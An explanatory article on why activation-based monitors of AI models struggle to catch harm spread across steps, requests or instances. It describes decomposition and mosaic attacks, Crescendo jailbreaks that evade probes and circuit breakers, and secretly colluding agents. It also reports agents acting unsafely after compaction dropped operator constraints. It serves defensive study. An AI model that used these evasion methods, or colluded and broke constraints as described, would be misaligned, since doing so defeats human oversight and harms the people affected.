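# Internal monitoring of AI models and harm spread over many steps or instances

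## How internal monitoring works and how harm can be spread out

Internal monitoring means watching the numbers an AI language model computes while it runs, as well as the text it writes and the actions it takes. Developers use it mainly to catch misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Researchers are also testing it on models that deceive or secretly work together.

Internal monitoring is appealing partly because it costs less. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that checking every exchange with a second, equally capable language model can double the cost, whereas the first model produces the internal numbers anyway, at no extra cost. Google now runs monitors of this type on user-facing versions of Gemini. Another reason, given by Mohsin and Rahman (2026) in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, is that models can hide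 information inside ordinary-looking text, so a monitor that reads only the conversation can in principle always be fooled.

Most such monitors judge one prompt or one conversation at a time, so they can miss a harmful task made up of steps that each look innocent. The steps may be far apart in one long run of a model, split across separate requests, or divided among several copies of the model. How much a monitor can still detect depends on what information the computation it examines contains.

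### What a forward pass can read

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word, according to a University of New Mexico explainer. The model's context is everything it can draw on when it produces the next token, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and tool results. The context window is the maximum size of the context, and it ranges from a few thousand tokens to over a million, depending on the model. A forward pass is one run of the model's computation over its context, and it produces one new token. The model then adds that token to the context and runs again, so a 500-token reply takes about 500 passes.

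During a pass, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises layer by layer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the two kinds of layer that do most of this computation. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process information within a single position of the context, and attention layers move information between positions. In text generation, under the transformer design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The activations at the last token of a long conversation can therefore carry information about its first line, if the model has learned to retrieve it.

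A company that serves a model runs many instances of it, each a running copy with its own context. The instances share weights, the fixed numbers that training produced, but attention layers don't carry information between contexts. Mohsin and Rahman write an agent's activations as a function of only its context, its weights and the text it is producing. An instance can use what another has learned only if a person or a program puts that information in its context.

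Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface through which programs call its Claude models as stateless, meaning that even in an ordinary conversation, the caller sends the whole history again with every request. (A beta feature lets the server keep the history, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.) The earlier "assistant" turns in that history don't have to come from Claude. If neither of two requests includes the other's history, they share no context, even if the same person sent them a second apart.

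A model can also lose access to earlier parts of a single conversation. As of October 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* noted that chat interfaces may drop the oldest text first, and that the API stripped the model's earlier reasoning from later turns. A pass late in a long run therefore reads only what is still in the context, which may be much less than what happened.

### What a probe, a feature and an attribution graph each describe

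A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from activations. Kramár and colleagues take one list of numbers per token, always from the same layer in the middle of the model. Their simplest probe multiplies each list x by learned weights w and averages over the n tokens of the prompt:

score = (1/n) · (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

The probe scores each token and averages the scores to judge the whole prompt. If the average passes a threshold, the system can intervene. But two harmful sentences in a very long prompt barely change the average. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long prompts with a design they call MultiMax, which keeps only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions.

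Anthropic's probes give a score at every token, so the system can judge a reply while the model is still writing it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the probes on labels that apply to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange usually opens with words that are harmless by themselves. They therefore weighted the training toward the tokens that matter most for the verdict, so that the probe can rate an opening as harmless until later text changes its meaning. Harm that builds up within one context is thus a familiar engineering problem, and a probe has some chance of detecting it because the activations at each token depend on everything before it.

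Researchers use features to try to make a model's activations understandable, because a single artificial neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the activations at a token as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries are called features, and many of them match a concept a person can name. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. With both methods, a feature is active at a particular token and layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoder dictionaries of up to 30 million features and found on the order of a hundred active at each token position.

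A feature can be narrower than its label suggests. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. A monitor that watches one feature labeled "stealing passwords" could similarly miss other cases of password theft.

Features interact, and a circuit is a set of connected internal components that together carry out an identifiable computation; *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. An attribution graph is a map of these interactions for one output token on one prompt. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues the nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate next tokens, and "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to capture. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

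A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

that is, the activity of the source times the strength of its connection to the target. Given a made-up organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG", and the graph traces that output back to the words Digital, Analytics and Group.

These graphs miss parts of the model's computation even on a single prompt. The original method treated the attention pattern as fixed, so it could show that information had moved from one token to another but not why the model took it from that token. Kamath and colleagues later added a way to explain that part. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a garbled request for a macro that searches files for passwords, nearly every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the graph could not show what in the request had led to the refusal.

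An attribution graph can trace influences back through its entire prompt, but not into another prompt. Transcoders also yield connection strengths that hold for every prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of these hard to interpret. These strengths also describe the model's wiring in general, so they don't record what particular instances did.

### Harm by combination

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formal definition of a harm that exists only in the combination of its parts. Write h for a harmful aim, q₁ to qₖ for a series of requests, and ⊨ for "realises". A decomposition attack, which splits the aim into parts, satisfies two conditions:

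q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h

qᵢ ⊭ h for every i

The requests cause harm only in combination. In the opposite case, called direct harm, a single message is enough to cause harm, and a monitor can recognise it without context.

Suppose an employee may look up team payroll totals but not individual salaries, and wants to know what one colleague earns. The employee asks one instance for the payroll of the six-person team, and it reports 420,000. The employee then asks another instance for the payroll of the same team without that colleague, and it reports 355,000. The employee subtracts the two on a notepad and gets the colleague's salary, 65,000. Both answers are permitted totals, and nobody asked either instance for a salary. If honest managers routinely ask both questions, a monitor that sees only one of the two instances has no evidence of misuse.

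If both questions are asked in one conversation, the context already holds the first total when the second arrives, so the model can add them. Pramod and colleagues express the difference as two probabilities: the chance that the aim is harmful is close to zero given the latest message alone, and close to one given the same message and the history.

The definition requires only that no single request achieves the aim h, so a single request can still be harmful in some smaller way. In one of the benchmark's simulated attacks, which takes 72 messages, the agent looks up a company's employee portal, drafts a notice in the style of an IT department, opens an email account, and sends the notice to employees. It then collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and emails the stolen data to the attacker. Only the last step completes the theft, but the phishing email, sent some forty messages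 earlier, is already harmful. None of the payroll questions is harmful on its own. Realistic attacks probably fall at many points between these two cases, and a monitor's chance of catching them varies accordingly.

### Where the plan sits

Harm can be spread over **one long trajectory**, the full sequence of one instance's inputs, outputs, tool calls and results during a task. The model itself may plan the harm, pursuing a hidden aim over hundreds of steps that each pass inspection. Or a user may plan it and give the model the steps one by one, as in the benchmark's decompositions, which have three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. The agent can then finish the job without recognising what the steps accomplish together. All the steps are in one context, at least until the oldest drop out of the window, but it is uncertain whether the model connects them and whether its activations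 show it.

When someone splits a harmful task into **separate requests with no shared context**, each model instance gets only a fragment and may be doing exactly what its operator wants. The whole plan exists only in that person's head or notes, so no instance's activations represent it. A defender first has to link requests from different sessions, and perhaps different accounts, to the same task or actor.

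A harmful plan can also be spread across **several instances that coordinate**. Many applications now run a group of model instances that send each other messages and make decisions together. Mohsin and Rahman describe the danger of secret collusion, in which some instances work toward an outcome the operator never approved and conceal it, although each message may look fine on its own.

One coordinating instance can also hold the plan. Pramod and colleagues consider an orchestrator that sends each part of a harmful task to a different sub-agent. No single sub-agent's record contains the full harmful task, so a monitor that watches the sub-agents one at a time does no better than one that reads single messages. The orchestrator's record contains every request it sent, so it is the natural place to look.

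Harm can arise without any agent planning it. Researchers have reported that collusion can emerge among AI trading agents without any instruction. The payroll leak could happen even without collusion. If one agent publishes the team's total pay in a weekly report and another publishes the total for the staff who remain after a transfer, anyone who reads both can subtract to find the pay of whoever left.

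Internal monitoring can in principle detect a plan in a model's context or weights, because the plan can leave a trace in that model's activations. There is no such trace if the plan is only in a person's head, or if the harm is an accident that nobody planned.

### How researchers score a monitor

A monitor usually gives each case a score and flags the case if the score is above a threshold the operator picks. Three measures describe how well the monitor works. Recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. AUROC (AUC in some papers) is the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

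A monitor might give four harmful conversations scores of 90, 80, 70 and 60. Of ten harmless conversations, nine score below 50 and one, perhaps a lecture on computer security, scores 95. There are 40 ways to pair a harmful conversation with a harmless one, and the harmful one scores higher in 36 of them, so the AUROC is 0.90. With the threshold at 55, the monitor flags all four harmful conversations and one harmless one, so recall is 100% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. An operator who can accept no false alarms must set the threshold above 95, which reduces recall to zero even though the AUROC is still 0.90.

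This is why recall means little without the false-alarm rate. Pramod and colleagues allow a false-alarm rate of 10%. Mohsin and Rahman mostly use 1%, and 0.1% where they have enough harmless cases to measure it. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, 10% would mean 100,000 false alarms and 1% would mean 10,000.

The benchmark also gives a first idea of how well a split harm can be detected from its individual parts. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors that read text, not activations. On the decomposition attacks, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message reached an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 78% of the attacks at a 10% false alarm rate. A monitor that saw the whole conversation up to that point reached 0.96 and caught 96%. The history helps, but most of these attacks could be detected from a single message, as the phishing email can. One language model wrote all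 the agent's messages and tool results in the benchmark, and Pramod and colleagues warn that good scores on it do not show robustness against an intentional adversary.

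## Why a single forward pass need not contain the harm

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe mosaic prompts, which are decomposition attacks that send each part to the model in a separate context. A filter may judge every part correctly and still fail, because it judges each one without access to the others or to the structure that joins them.

The paper covers only filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and it explicitly excludes methods that use internal representations. But the argument also applies to activations, because a model computes them from its weights and context. The model also samples each token randomly, but the sampling works the same way whoever is asking.

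### The bound

Suppose a harmful project sends requests to some instances of a model, and innocent users send requests to other instances with the same weights. Let P be the probability distribution of the contexts in the harmful project, and Q the distribution of the innocent contexts. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of contexts A:

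TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

A monitor with a fixed threshold flags some contexts and passes the rest. If A is the set it flags, its recall is P(A) and its false-alarm rate is Q(A), so

recall − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

A monitor that reads activations is under the same limit. If φ is the function that turns a context into activations, a monitor that flags every activation pattern in a set B flags every context that φ sends into B. Those contexts are themselves a set of contexts, so the two distributions of activations can't be further apart than P and Q. This is a case of the data processing inequality, a general result that processing data, even with randomness added, can't make two sources easier to tell apart. A better probe or a complete attribution graph is more processing, so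 it doesn't raise the limit.

If P and Q are the same, recall equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold and the AUROC is 0.5, so the monitor does no better than random spot checks. If the distance is 0.05, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% has a recall of at most 6%, and its AUROC is at most about 0.55.

The bound applies to a monitor that judges one context at a time. Small differences can add up over many contexts, and a monitor that compares contexts can detect harm even when each one looks innocent.

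### Two bits and their exclusive-or

The smallest exact example has two instances. Each independently receives one of two equally likely requests, labeled 0 and 1. The harm occurs exactly when the two requests differ, so H = X ⊕ Y, where X and Y are the requests, H is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and ⊕ is exclusive-or.

| Request to instance A (X) | Request to instance B (Y) | Harm (H) |
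|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

Before anyone reads anything, the chance of harm is one half. Suppose a monitor on instance A finds a 0. Harm now depends on whether instance B received a 1, and the chance of that is one half. If the monitor finds a 1, the chance is again one half. Mutual information, written I, measures how many bits of uncertainty about H a reading removes. There is 1 bit to begin with, so

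I(X; H) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

I(Y; H) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

I(X, Y; H) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Either request alone carries no information about the harm, and the pair settles it completely.

Adding up risk scores doesn't help here. A well-calibrated monitor on each instance gives a score of one half in all four rows of the table, so the total is the same whether or not harm occurs. To detect the harm, each monitor would have to report which request it read to a system that receives both reports. A company that keeps only a risk score for each conversation discards this evidence.

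The example extends to any number of parts. We can choose all the bits but one at random, then set the last so that the exclusive-or of the whole set equals a secret bit. Anyone missing even one of the bits learns nothing about the secret. The payroll totals described earlier are a less perfect case, since someone who sees a single total learns a little about each salary.

### How closely the inputs have to match

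The argument applies in full only if an attacker sends the same kinds of requests as innocent users, in the same proportions, which is hard to do. If 40% of a project's requests mention a specialised technique that appears in only 1% of innocent requests, a monitor that flags the technique has 40% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Even so, such a monitor may not be much use by itself. If one request in 100,000 belongs to the project, ten million requests include 100 harmful ones, and the monitor flags 40 of them. It also flags about 100,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 2,500 is correct.

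The bound can also be used in reverse to test how well a set of attacks is disguised. In the benchmark of Pramod and colleagues, monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the decomposition attacks. If the total variation distance between harmful and harmless conversations is d, the AUROC can be at most 1 − (1 − d)²/2, so an AUROC of 0.95 requires a distance of at least 0.68. These attacks are therefore far from the case where detection is impossible, although the monitors had a new chance to detect them at every message the agent wrote.

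Glukhov and colleagues point out that mosaic prompts also require the attacker to know how the parts fit together and which acceptable requests will produce them. A model will supply single letters, for example, and any text can be built from them, but someone who can arrange them into the forbidden text already has it. The more innocent the parts are, the more of the harmful knowledge the attacker tends to need beforehand. So not every harmless answer is a danger, and the argument matters most where the model supplies something valuable that many honest people also ask for.

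### When activations add something to the text

A monitor that has the weights and the complete context could run the model again and compute the activations itself, so the activations contain no information that it lacks. They can still help the monitor when it can't see the whole context, when the weights encode a goal, or when the model has computed something that is hard to extract from the text.

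Mohsin and Rahman tested a monitor that had access to only part of the agents' context. Groups of agents discussed a decision over four rounds, and starting in some round, several of them had a private instruction to steer the group. The monitor received each agent's public messages and activations, but not its instructions or the private channel. Until the instruction arrived, a colluding agent's input was identical to an honest agent's, so no probe could do better than chance. After that, the activations depended on text the monitor couldn't read. An alarm built on the strongest probe caught 93% of the attempts during the discussion, with 0.8% false alarms, and it usually went off in the round the instruction arrived.

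The bound above assumes that harmful and innocent instances have the same weights. If someone trains a goal into the weights of only some instances, those instances can compute different activations from the others on the same text, and Mohsin and Rahman found that probes can pick them out. If every instance runs the altered weights, comparing them with each other won't reveal the goal. The defender then needs an unaltered model for comparison, or a probe already trained to recognise goals of that type.

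Computation matters because the data processing inequality concerns what a reader with unlimited skill and time could work out, while a real monitor can do only limited computation. Anyone with the key can recover the plain text of an encrypted message, but a small classifier that reads the ciphertext won't find it. If a model decodes the message to answer it, its activations may contain the plain meaning in a form that a linear probe can read.

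Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme case of this, in which a user asks for a forbidden text one bit at a time, each in a new context, and has the model encode each bit as one of two permitted replies. A filter that reads only outputs can't stop this if it allows even two different replies. But the request has to specify the forbidden text, and the model has to work out the relevant piece of it before replying, so a monitor that reads the inputs or activations might detect the attack. Detection is less likely if the model has an external program do the encoding, since the activations then need not contain the result.

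There is little evidence so far that probes beat a good monitor that reads the same text. Mohsin and Rahman trained a classifier on word counts from the agents' complete prompts and private messages. It caught 49% of the attempts in the committee task at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the probe caught 86%. The probe evidently detected the instruction across different wordings better than word counts could. A capable language model would be a much stronger baseline, and Mohsin and Rahman concede that a monitor with access to the prompts would see the instruction directly.

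In each of these situations, one instance's activations do not contain information that is only in another instance's context. Interpretability can give a fuller reading of a single pass, but a defender still has to combine the readings.

### Inference control in databases

Database researchers were working on the same problem in the 1970s. In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning distinguish inference controls from two more familiar safeguards. Access controls regulate who may read or write which data, and flow controls regulate how values spread from one set of data to another. Inference controls are meant to stop someone from deducing a secret by comparing the answers to a careful series of permitted questions.

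A salary database that refuses questions about too few people can still reveal one person's salary. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows how easily this happens, using the example of a college with twelve employees whose database refuses any question that covers fewer than two people or more than ten. A questioner knows that Dodd is the only female professor of computer science and wants her salary. The database won't answer that directly, but it will report that the five women together earn $90,000 and that the four women who aren't computer science professors earn $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

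That method needs some prior knowledge about the target. Denning and colleagues also found a "general tracker", a single formula that lets someone with no such knowledge work out the answer to any refused question by asking at most six permitted ones. Almost every database has a general tracker, and it is usually easy to find. Limits on the number of people a question can cover would make the database useless for statistics if they were strict enough to make it safe.

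Denning and Schlorer's 1983 survey, *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, sorts restrictions on a database's answers by whether they track earlier queries. Memoryless controls evaluate each query on its own. Audit-based controls keep a record of past answers and check whether a new answer, combined with those, would reveal a secret. A monitor that reads one forward pass and then discards what it read is a memoryless control.

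Keeping a trail has limits. Denning and Schlorer note that proving a sensitive figure safe from exact disclosure is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases. A trail also works only if the defender can tell which questions come from the same person, or from people who share their answers. Databases are the easier case, because most deductions only require adding and subtracting. Nobody has comparably simple rules for what can be deduced from a collection of answers in ordinary language.

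### Properties of sets of runs

Computer scientists can state precisely what a monitor of single runs misses. A trace is the sequence of states a system goes through in one run. A trace property is a set of allowed traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in the set. The rule "never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because an inspector can check each run on its own.

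Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, study requirements that can't be checked one run at a time. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it specifies which whole sets of runs a system may have. One of their examples is a service that must respond within one second on average over all its runs. A run with a ten-second delay may be acceptable if most other runs are quick, so inspecting that run alone can't show whether the service meets the requirement.

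Another example generalizes the exclusive-or case. A system stores a secret by splitting it into k shares, and it must never output all k of them, even across separate runs. Clarkson and Schneider call this rule a k-safety hyperproperty, because at most k partial runs are needed to prove that the system has broken it.

They also prove that one can check any k-safety hyperproperty of a system by checking an ordinary safety property of a product system, whose states combine the states of k copies running side by side. Every violation then shows up within one trace of the product. For language models, the theorem suggests a monitor that reads k instances jointly, as if they were a single system.

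A service with a million conversations a day has about 500 billion pairs of conversations, and far more groups of three. Checking every combination is infeasible, so the defender needs some way to pick out the instances that belong together. Clarkson and Schneider show that if the rule covers secrets split into any number of shares, reading any fixed number of instances together is not enough.

Their theorem is about verifying everything a system could do, whereas a monitor has only the runs that took place. The distinction between trace properties and hyperproperties applies to both. An alarm that checks each instance separately can enforce rules about single instances, but it can enforce only a stricter or looser substitute for a rule about a combination of instances.

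### How much permitted answers leak

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, bring these ideas to language models and put a number on the leak. They imagine an "inferential adversary", who doesn't need the model to produce anything forbidden and only wants to become more confident of a forbidden answer. If the adversary's belief in the correct answer is p before the conversations and p′ after them, the leakage is

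p′ · log(p′ / p)

The measure includes the adversary's final probability, p′, as a factor, so a rise from 10% to 90% counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%.

Now suppose a provider guarantees that no single answer leaks more than a small amount ε in expectation. Glukhov and colleagues prove that, over k separate contexts, the total leakage is at most

k·ε + a term for how the answers depend on one another

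They measure this dependence given the answer the adversary wants. If one true fact determines all the model's replies, the dependence term is zero, and the total leak is at most the sum of the individual leaks. In the exclusive-or case, each bit alone has no mutual information with the harm, so k·ε is zero. But once the harm is known, either bit determines the other, so the dependence term is 1 bit and accounts for the entire leak, which even a perfect limit on each individual answer would not prevent.

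The same paper reports an experiment with real models. A small model receives a multiple-choice question about hazardous biology or chemistry, splits it into harmless-looking subquestions, sends these to a larger model, and uses the replies to answer the original question. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, filters the larger model's inputs and outputs. The researchers kept only questions that this filter flags when asked directly.

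On the biology questions, decomposition with a version of Mistral 7B as the small model had an average leakage of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, a method in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies. A decomposition attack typically took six exchanges, and the filter flagged an average of 0.34 of them, compared with 1.15 for PAIR. With a version of Llama 8B as the small model, decomposition leaked less (0.59) but triggered only 0.03 flags per attack. The advantage over PAIR also held on the chemistry questions, although the difference with Mistral was not statistically significant. The filter read text, so the experiment does not show what a probe on the larger model would have caught.

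A provider can limit the leakage by withholding answers at random, and Glukhov and colleagues calculate how much usefulness this sacrifices. Suppose the most revealing answer leaks 1 unit, the provider will tolerate a total of 1 unit over twenty contexts, and the dependence term is zero. Each context may then leak only a twentieth of a unit, so the model can answer just 5% of the time, and honest users who ask the same questions lose 95% of the value. A provider that could tell which contexts belong together wouldn't have to apply this limit to everyone.

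### Monitoring whoever holds the plan

One objection is that monitoring the planner should be enough, because someone has to choose the requests that make up a harmful task and assemble the results.

This is right when the planner is a model that the defender monitors, such as the orchestrator described earlier. Its context contains the aim, so the bound allows a monitor of that context to succeed even if the sub-agents look innocent. The objection also partly holds when a human attacker needs help with the plan. Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that a user might get the structure of a mosaic attack from the model itself. That request could reveal the plan, unless innocent users ask for the same thing.

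If a person plans the harm, the planning produces no activations to read. Glukhov and colleagues mention an example from Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which several robots each perform an act that seems innocent to them and together poison a human. Inspecting the robots one by one would not have exposed the poisoner. A defender can still monitor the person's account, and the 2023 paper recommends this type of user monitoring along with access controls. It requires linking requests to a person rather than reading a model's internals.

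The planner can also be a model that nobody monitors. In the 2024 experiment, the small model had the original question and kept a running list of subquestions and answers, while the larger model received only self-contained subquestions. The experiment shows that a planner can be much weaker than the model it exploits. Models with seven or eight billion parameters can run on a good home computer, where the provider of the larger model has no access to their activations.

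Harm can also arise without a planner. A service's average response time can become unacceptable even if no single run aims to slow it down. Or suppose a bank lets its support instances waive a late fee whenever a customer reports hardship. Each waiver follows the rules, and no instance has the monthly total in its context, yet the bank may end up giving away more than it can afford. An ordinary running total of waived fees would reveal the problem, but a probe on any of the instances would not.

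## What activations show late in a long trajectory

When every step of a harmful task takes place in one conversation, the model has the whole series in its context, so the information bound no longer rules out detection. The activations could reflect what the steps add up to, but experiments so far have produced mixed results on whether they do.

Suppose the employee in the payroll example asks for both totals in one conversation, and a probe raises no alarm. The activations may lack the information needed to detect the leak, because the first total has dropped out of the context or because the model never compared the two. The model may instead represent both totals, and even their difference, as ordinary arithmetic rather than as a leak. Or the activations may distinguish the leak clearly, but the probe responds to the wrong pattern because the developers trained it on single questions.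 Better training data can fix the probe in this last case, but it can't recover a total that has dropped out of the context.

### What carries over between steps

For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much token t takes from an earlier token j, the layer compares the query of t with the key of j:

α(t, j) = exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d) / (sum of exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) over all i ≤ t)

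Here q is a query, k is a key and d is the length of each list. The layer then adds up the values of all tokens up to t, each multiplied by its weight α.

A token's keys and values don't depend on later tokens, so they stay the same as the text grows. Servers usually store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. This cache is the internal state that persists from one step of a run to the next. A server can delete it and rebuild it from the same text.

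The cache also limits where a combined harm can show up. The model computed the entries for the first payroll total before it received the second question, so those entries can't represent that total as half of a leak, and scoring the early tokens again won't reveal it. If the model represents the combination at all, it does so at a later token, after retrieving both totals.

Long runs eventually need more space than the context offers, so agent systems use context compaction, which *Slipstream* (2026) describes as routine in recent systems. The agent pauses while a language model writes a summary, then continues with the summary in place of the original context. Systems often do this well before the context is full, because models tend to perform worse on very long contexts. *RECAP* (2026) formally describes compaction as dividing a run into segments, with each new summary based on the previous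 summary and whatever has happened since. A detail from the first segment therefore reaches the fourth only if three summaries in a row keep it. Compaction also discards the old keys and values, because the model computes new ones for the new text.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build in real coding sessions. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested what agents do after such a loss, using legitimate tasks that also offered an opportunity to do something unsafe. Agents acted unsafely in 87 of 100 runs when the summary left out the operator's constraints, but never when they had the full context or a summary that kept the constraints. The scenarios were deliberately high-risk, so 87% is not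 an estimate for everyday use.

A rule can also lose influence while it is still in the context, because models make less use of some parts of a long text. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this from deletion by compaction, and describes an attack that makes the summary leave out a legitimate rule. Later activations may still carry a trace of a rule that has lost influence, but they can't show that the agent is breaking a rule that a summary has deleted.

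The same is true of the earlier steps in a decomposition. If a summary shortens "team payroll: 420,000" to "answered a payroll question", the model can no longer work out the colleague's salary from the second total, and a probe can't detect that the two totals are related. A monitor that recorded its readings before the compaction would still have them.

### Replies at the end of a gradual conversation

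In a Crescendo attack, a user begins with harmless questions about a subject and builds on the model's replies until the model writes something it would refuse to write if asked directly. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects activations in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and in a version of it that other researchers had hardened against harmful requests.

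The researchers first collected activations from 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful single-turn exchanges. For every token in each reply, they recorded the 4,096 activation values at one layer, then trained small neural networks, called probes, to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones. The probes classified 99.7% of held-out tokens correctly on the original model and 99.9% on the hardened one.

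The team then applied the probes to five successful Crescendo conversations they had carried out by hand. They kept the final reply fixed and varied only how many of the preceding turns the model received with it. As they added turns, the probes tended to classify fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. In four of the five conversations, most of the drop came with the first added turn. With the full conversation in context, the reply was closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones. When they replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the harmful content, the share of tokens classified as harmful rose significantly.

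Putting the whole conversation into a single user message gave nearly the same results, so the alternation of turns was not the cause. In some conversations, the model's own earlier replies were part of the cause. When the researchers hid those replies from the final reply, the probes classified more of the final reply as harmful. In other conversations, hiding them made little difference, and the user's prompts seemed to matter more.

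Unlike the payroll leak, the final reply in these conversations is harmful on its own, yet the probes were less likely to detect it when given more context. The text monitors of Pramod and colleagues, by contrast, became more accurate when they had access to the history. The probes evidently could not use the added context in the same way.

The hardened model had a defence called circuit breakers, which also relies on activations. The defence's developers fine-tuned the model so that its activations on harmful exchanges point at right angles to those of the original model, which disrupts a harmful reply as the model writes it. They had reported that single-turn attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks with ten harmful aims, 20 attempts at each, and 54.2% succeeded, compared with 64.2% on the original model. The 3.8% figure comes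 from different attacks, and the verdicts of the language model that judged success sometimes did not fit the researchers' definition of it, but a gap of fifty percentage points still suggests that the defence transfers poorly to gradual conversations.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each prompt lacks explicitly harmful content, so the model's activations stay in a benign region until the end. The model's behaviour partly supports this, because it refused the same aims when they asked directly. But they also caution that the probes may have picked up some other difference between single-turn exchanges and long conversations. The probes' errors could therefore arise because the model doesn't represent the reply as harmful, or because the probes were trained on the wrong examples.

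### Drift over a whole conversation

Some newer monitors compare activations across turns. *NeuroFilter* (2026) uses "activation velocity", the change in the model's activations from one turn to the next, because a probe on single turns can miss a conversation that moves gradually toward a violation. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) measures the total change since the start instead:

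drift at turn t = (hₜ − h₀)·u

where hₜ is the list of activations at turn t, h₀ the list at the start, and u a direction that the researchers associate with risk. The paper reports near-perfect detection of harmful goals that users assembled from individually permissible turns. This is close to the payroll case, and it suggests that the activations can carry the accumulated harm even if a single-turn probe misses it.

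The defender can't tell from the alarm what to remove. The turn that triggers it is one of the user's own requests, and *Representation Transitions* found that withholding that turn did not suppress the attack, because the remaining turns still contained the decomposed attack.

Activations also drift in harmless conversations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in activation space that runs from a model's usual assistant persona toward other characters. The researchers had GPT-5 play the user in 100 conversations per subject area with the open model Qwen 3 32B, and averaged the activations at each turn. The model stayed within the normal assistant range in coding and writing conversations. It drifted far outside it, without any jailbreak attempt, when the user was working through emotional problems or the conversation turned to philosophical questions about AI and self-awareness.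 Drift can be quick. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work that found a significant change of persona within eight rounds when a Llama 2 model talked to itself.

Persona drift is therefore a doubtful sign of harm that builds up over many steps. A monitor that relies on it could flag a distressed user who is doing nothing wrong and miss a coding agent that carries out a harmful project without leaving its usual persona. Such a monitor may still help detect a model that starts to behave strangely.

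A monitor can also score well on a test by relying on general features of conversations. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found this in probes meant to detect malicious instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. Across six agents working over many steps, the probes relied partly on position, length and formatting. Measures of drift from the start of a conversation could have the same problem, since long conversations have more time to drift.

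A convincing test therefore needs harmless conversations that are as long as the attacks and cover similar subjects. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) warns that long technical discussions between a model and a legitimate expert can produce activation patterns resembling malicious planning. A chemist's long series of questions about reactions is harder to distinguish from an attack than a request for a cooking recipe.

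### Keeping track of a changing fact

To recognise an accumulated harm, a model often has to keep track of what earlier steps changed. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested a simple version of this. An agent tidied a file system with four files, each either locked or unlocked, and had to avoid moving or deleting locked files. A background program sometimes switched a file's lock and announced which file it had switched, but not whether the file was now locked. The agent could work this out from the file's last stated status and the number of switches since then. The full history stayed in its context.

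The researchers trained linear probes to predict whether each file was locked, using the activations of the open model Qwen3-8B at the last token before it began reasoning for the step. They compared the probes with methods that used only the text. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on locked and unlocked files, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 0.79 |
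| Classifier based on weighted word counts | 0.78 |
| Rule that repeats the last lock value in the text | 0.76 |
| Program that replays the log step by step | 1.00 |

The probes' accuracy fell from 0.92–0.96 just after the text stated a lock's value to 0.55–0.70 five turns later, a decline that can't be seen in their average accuracy.

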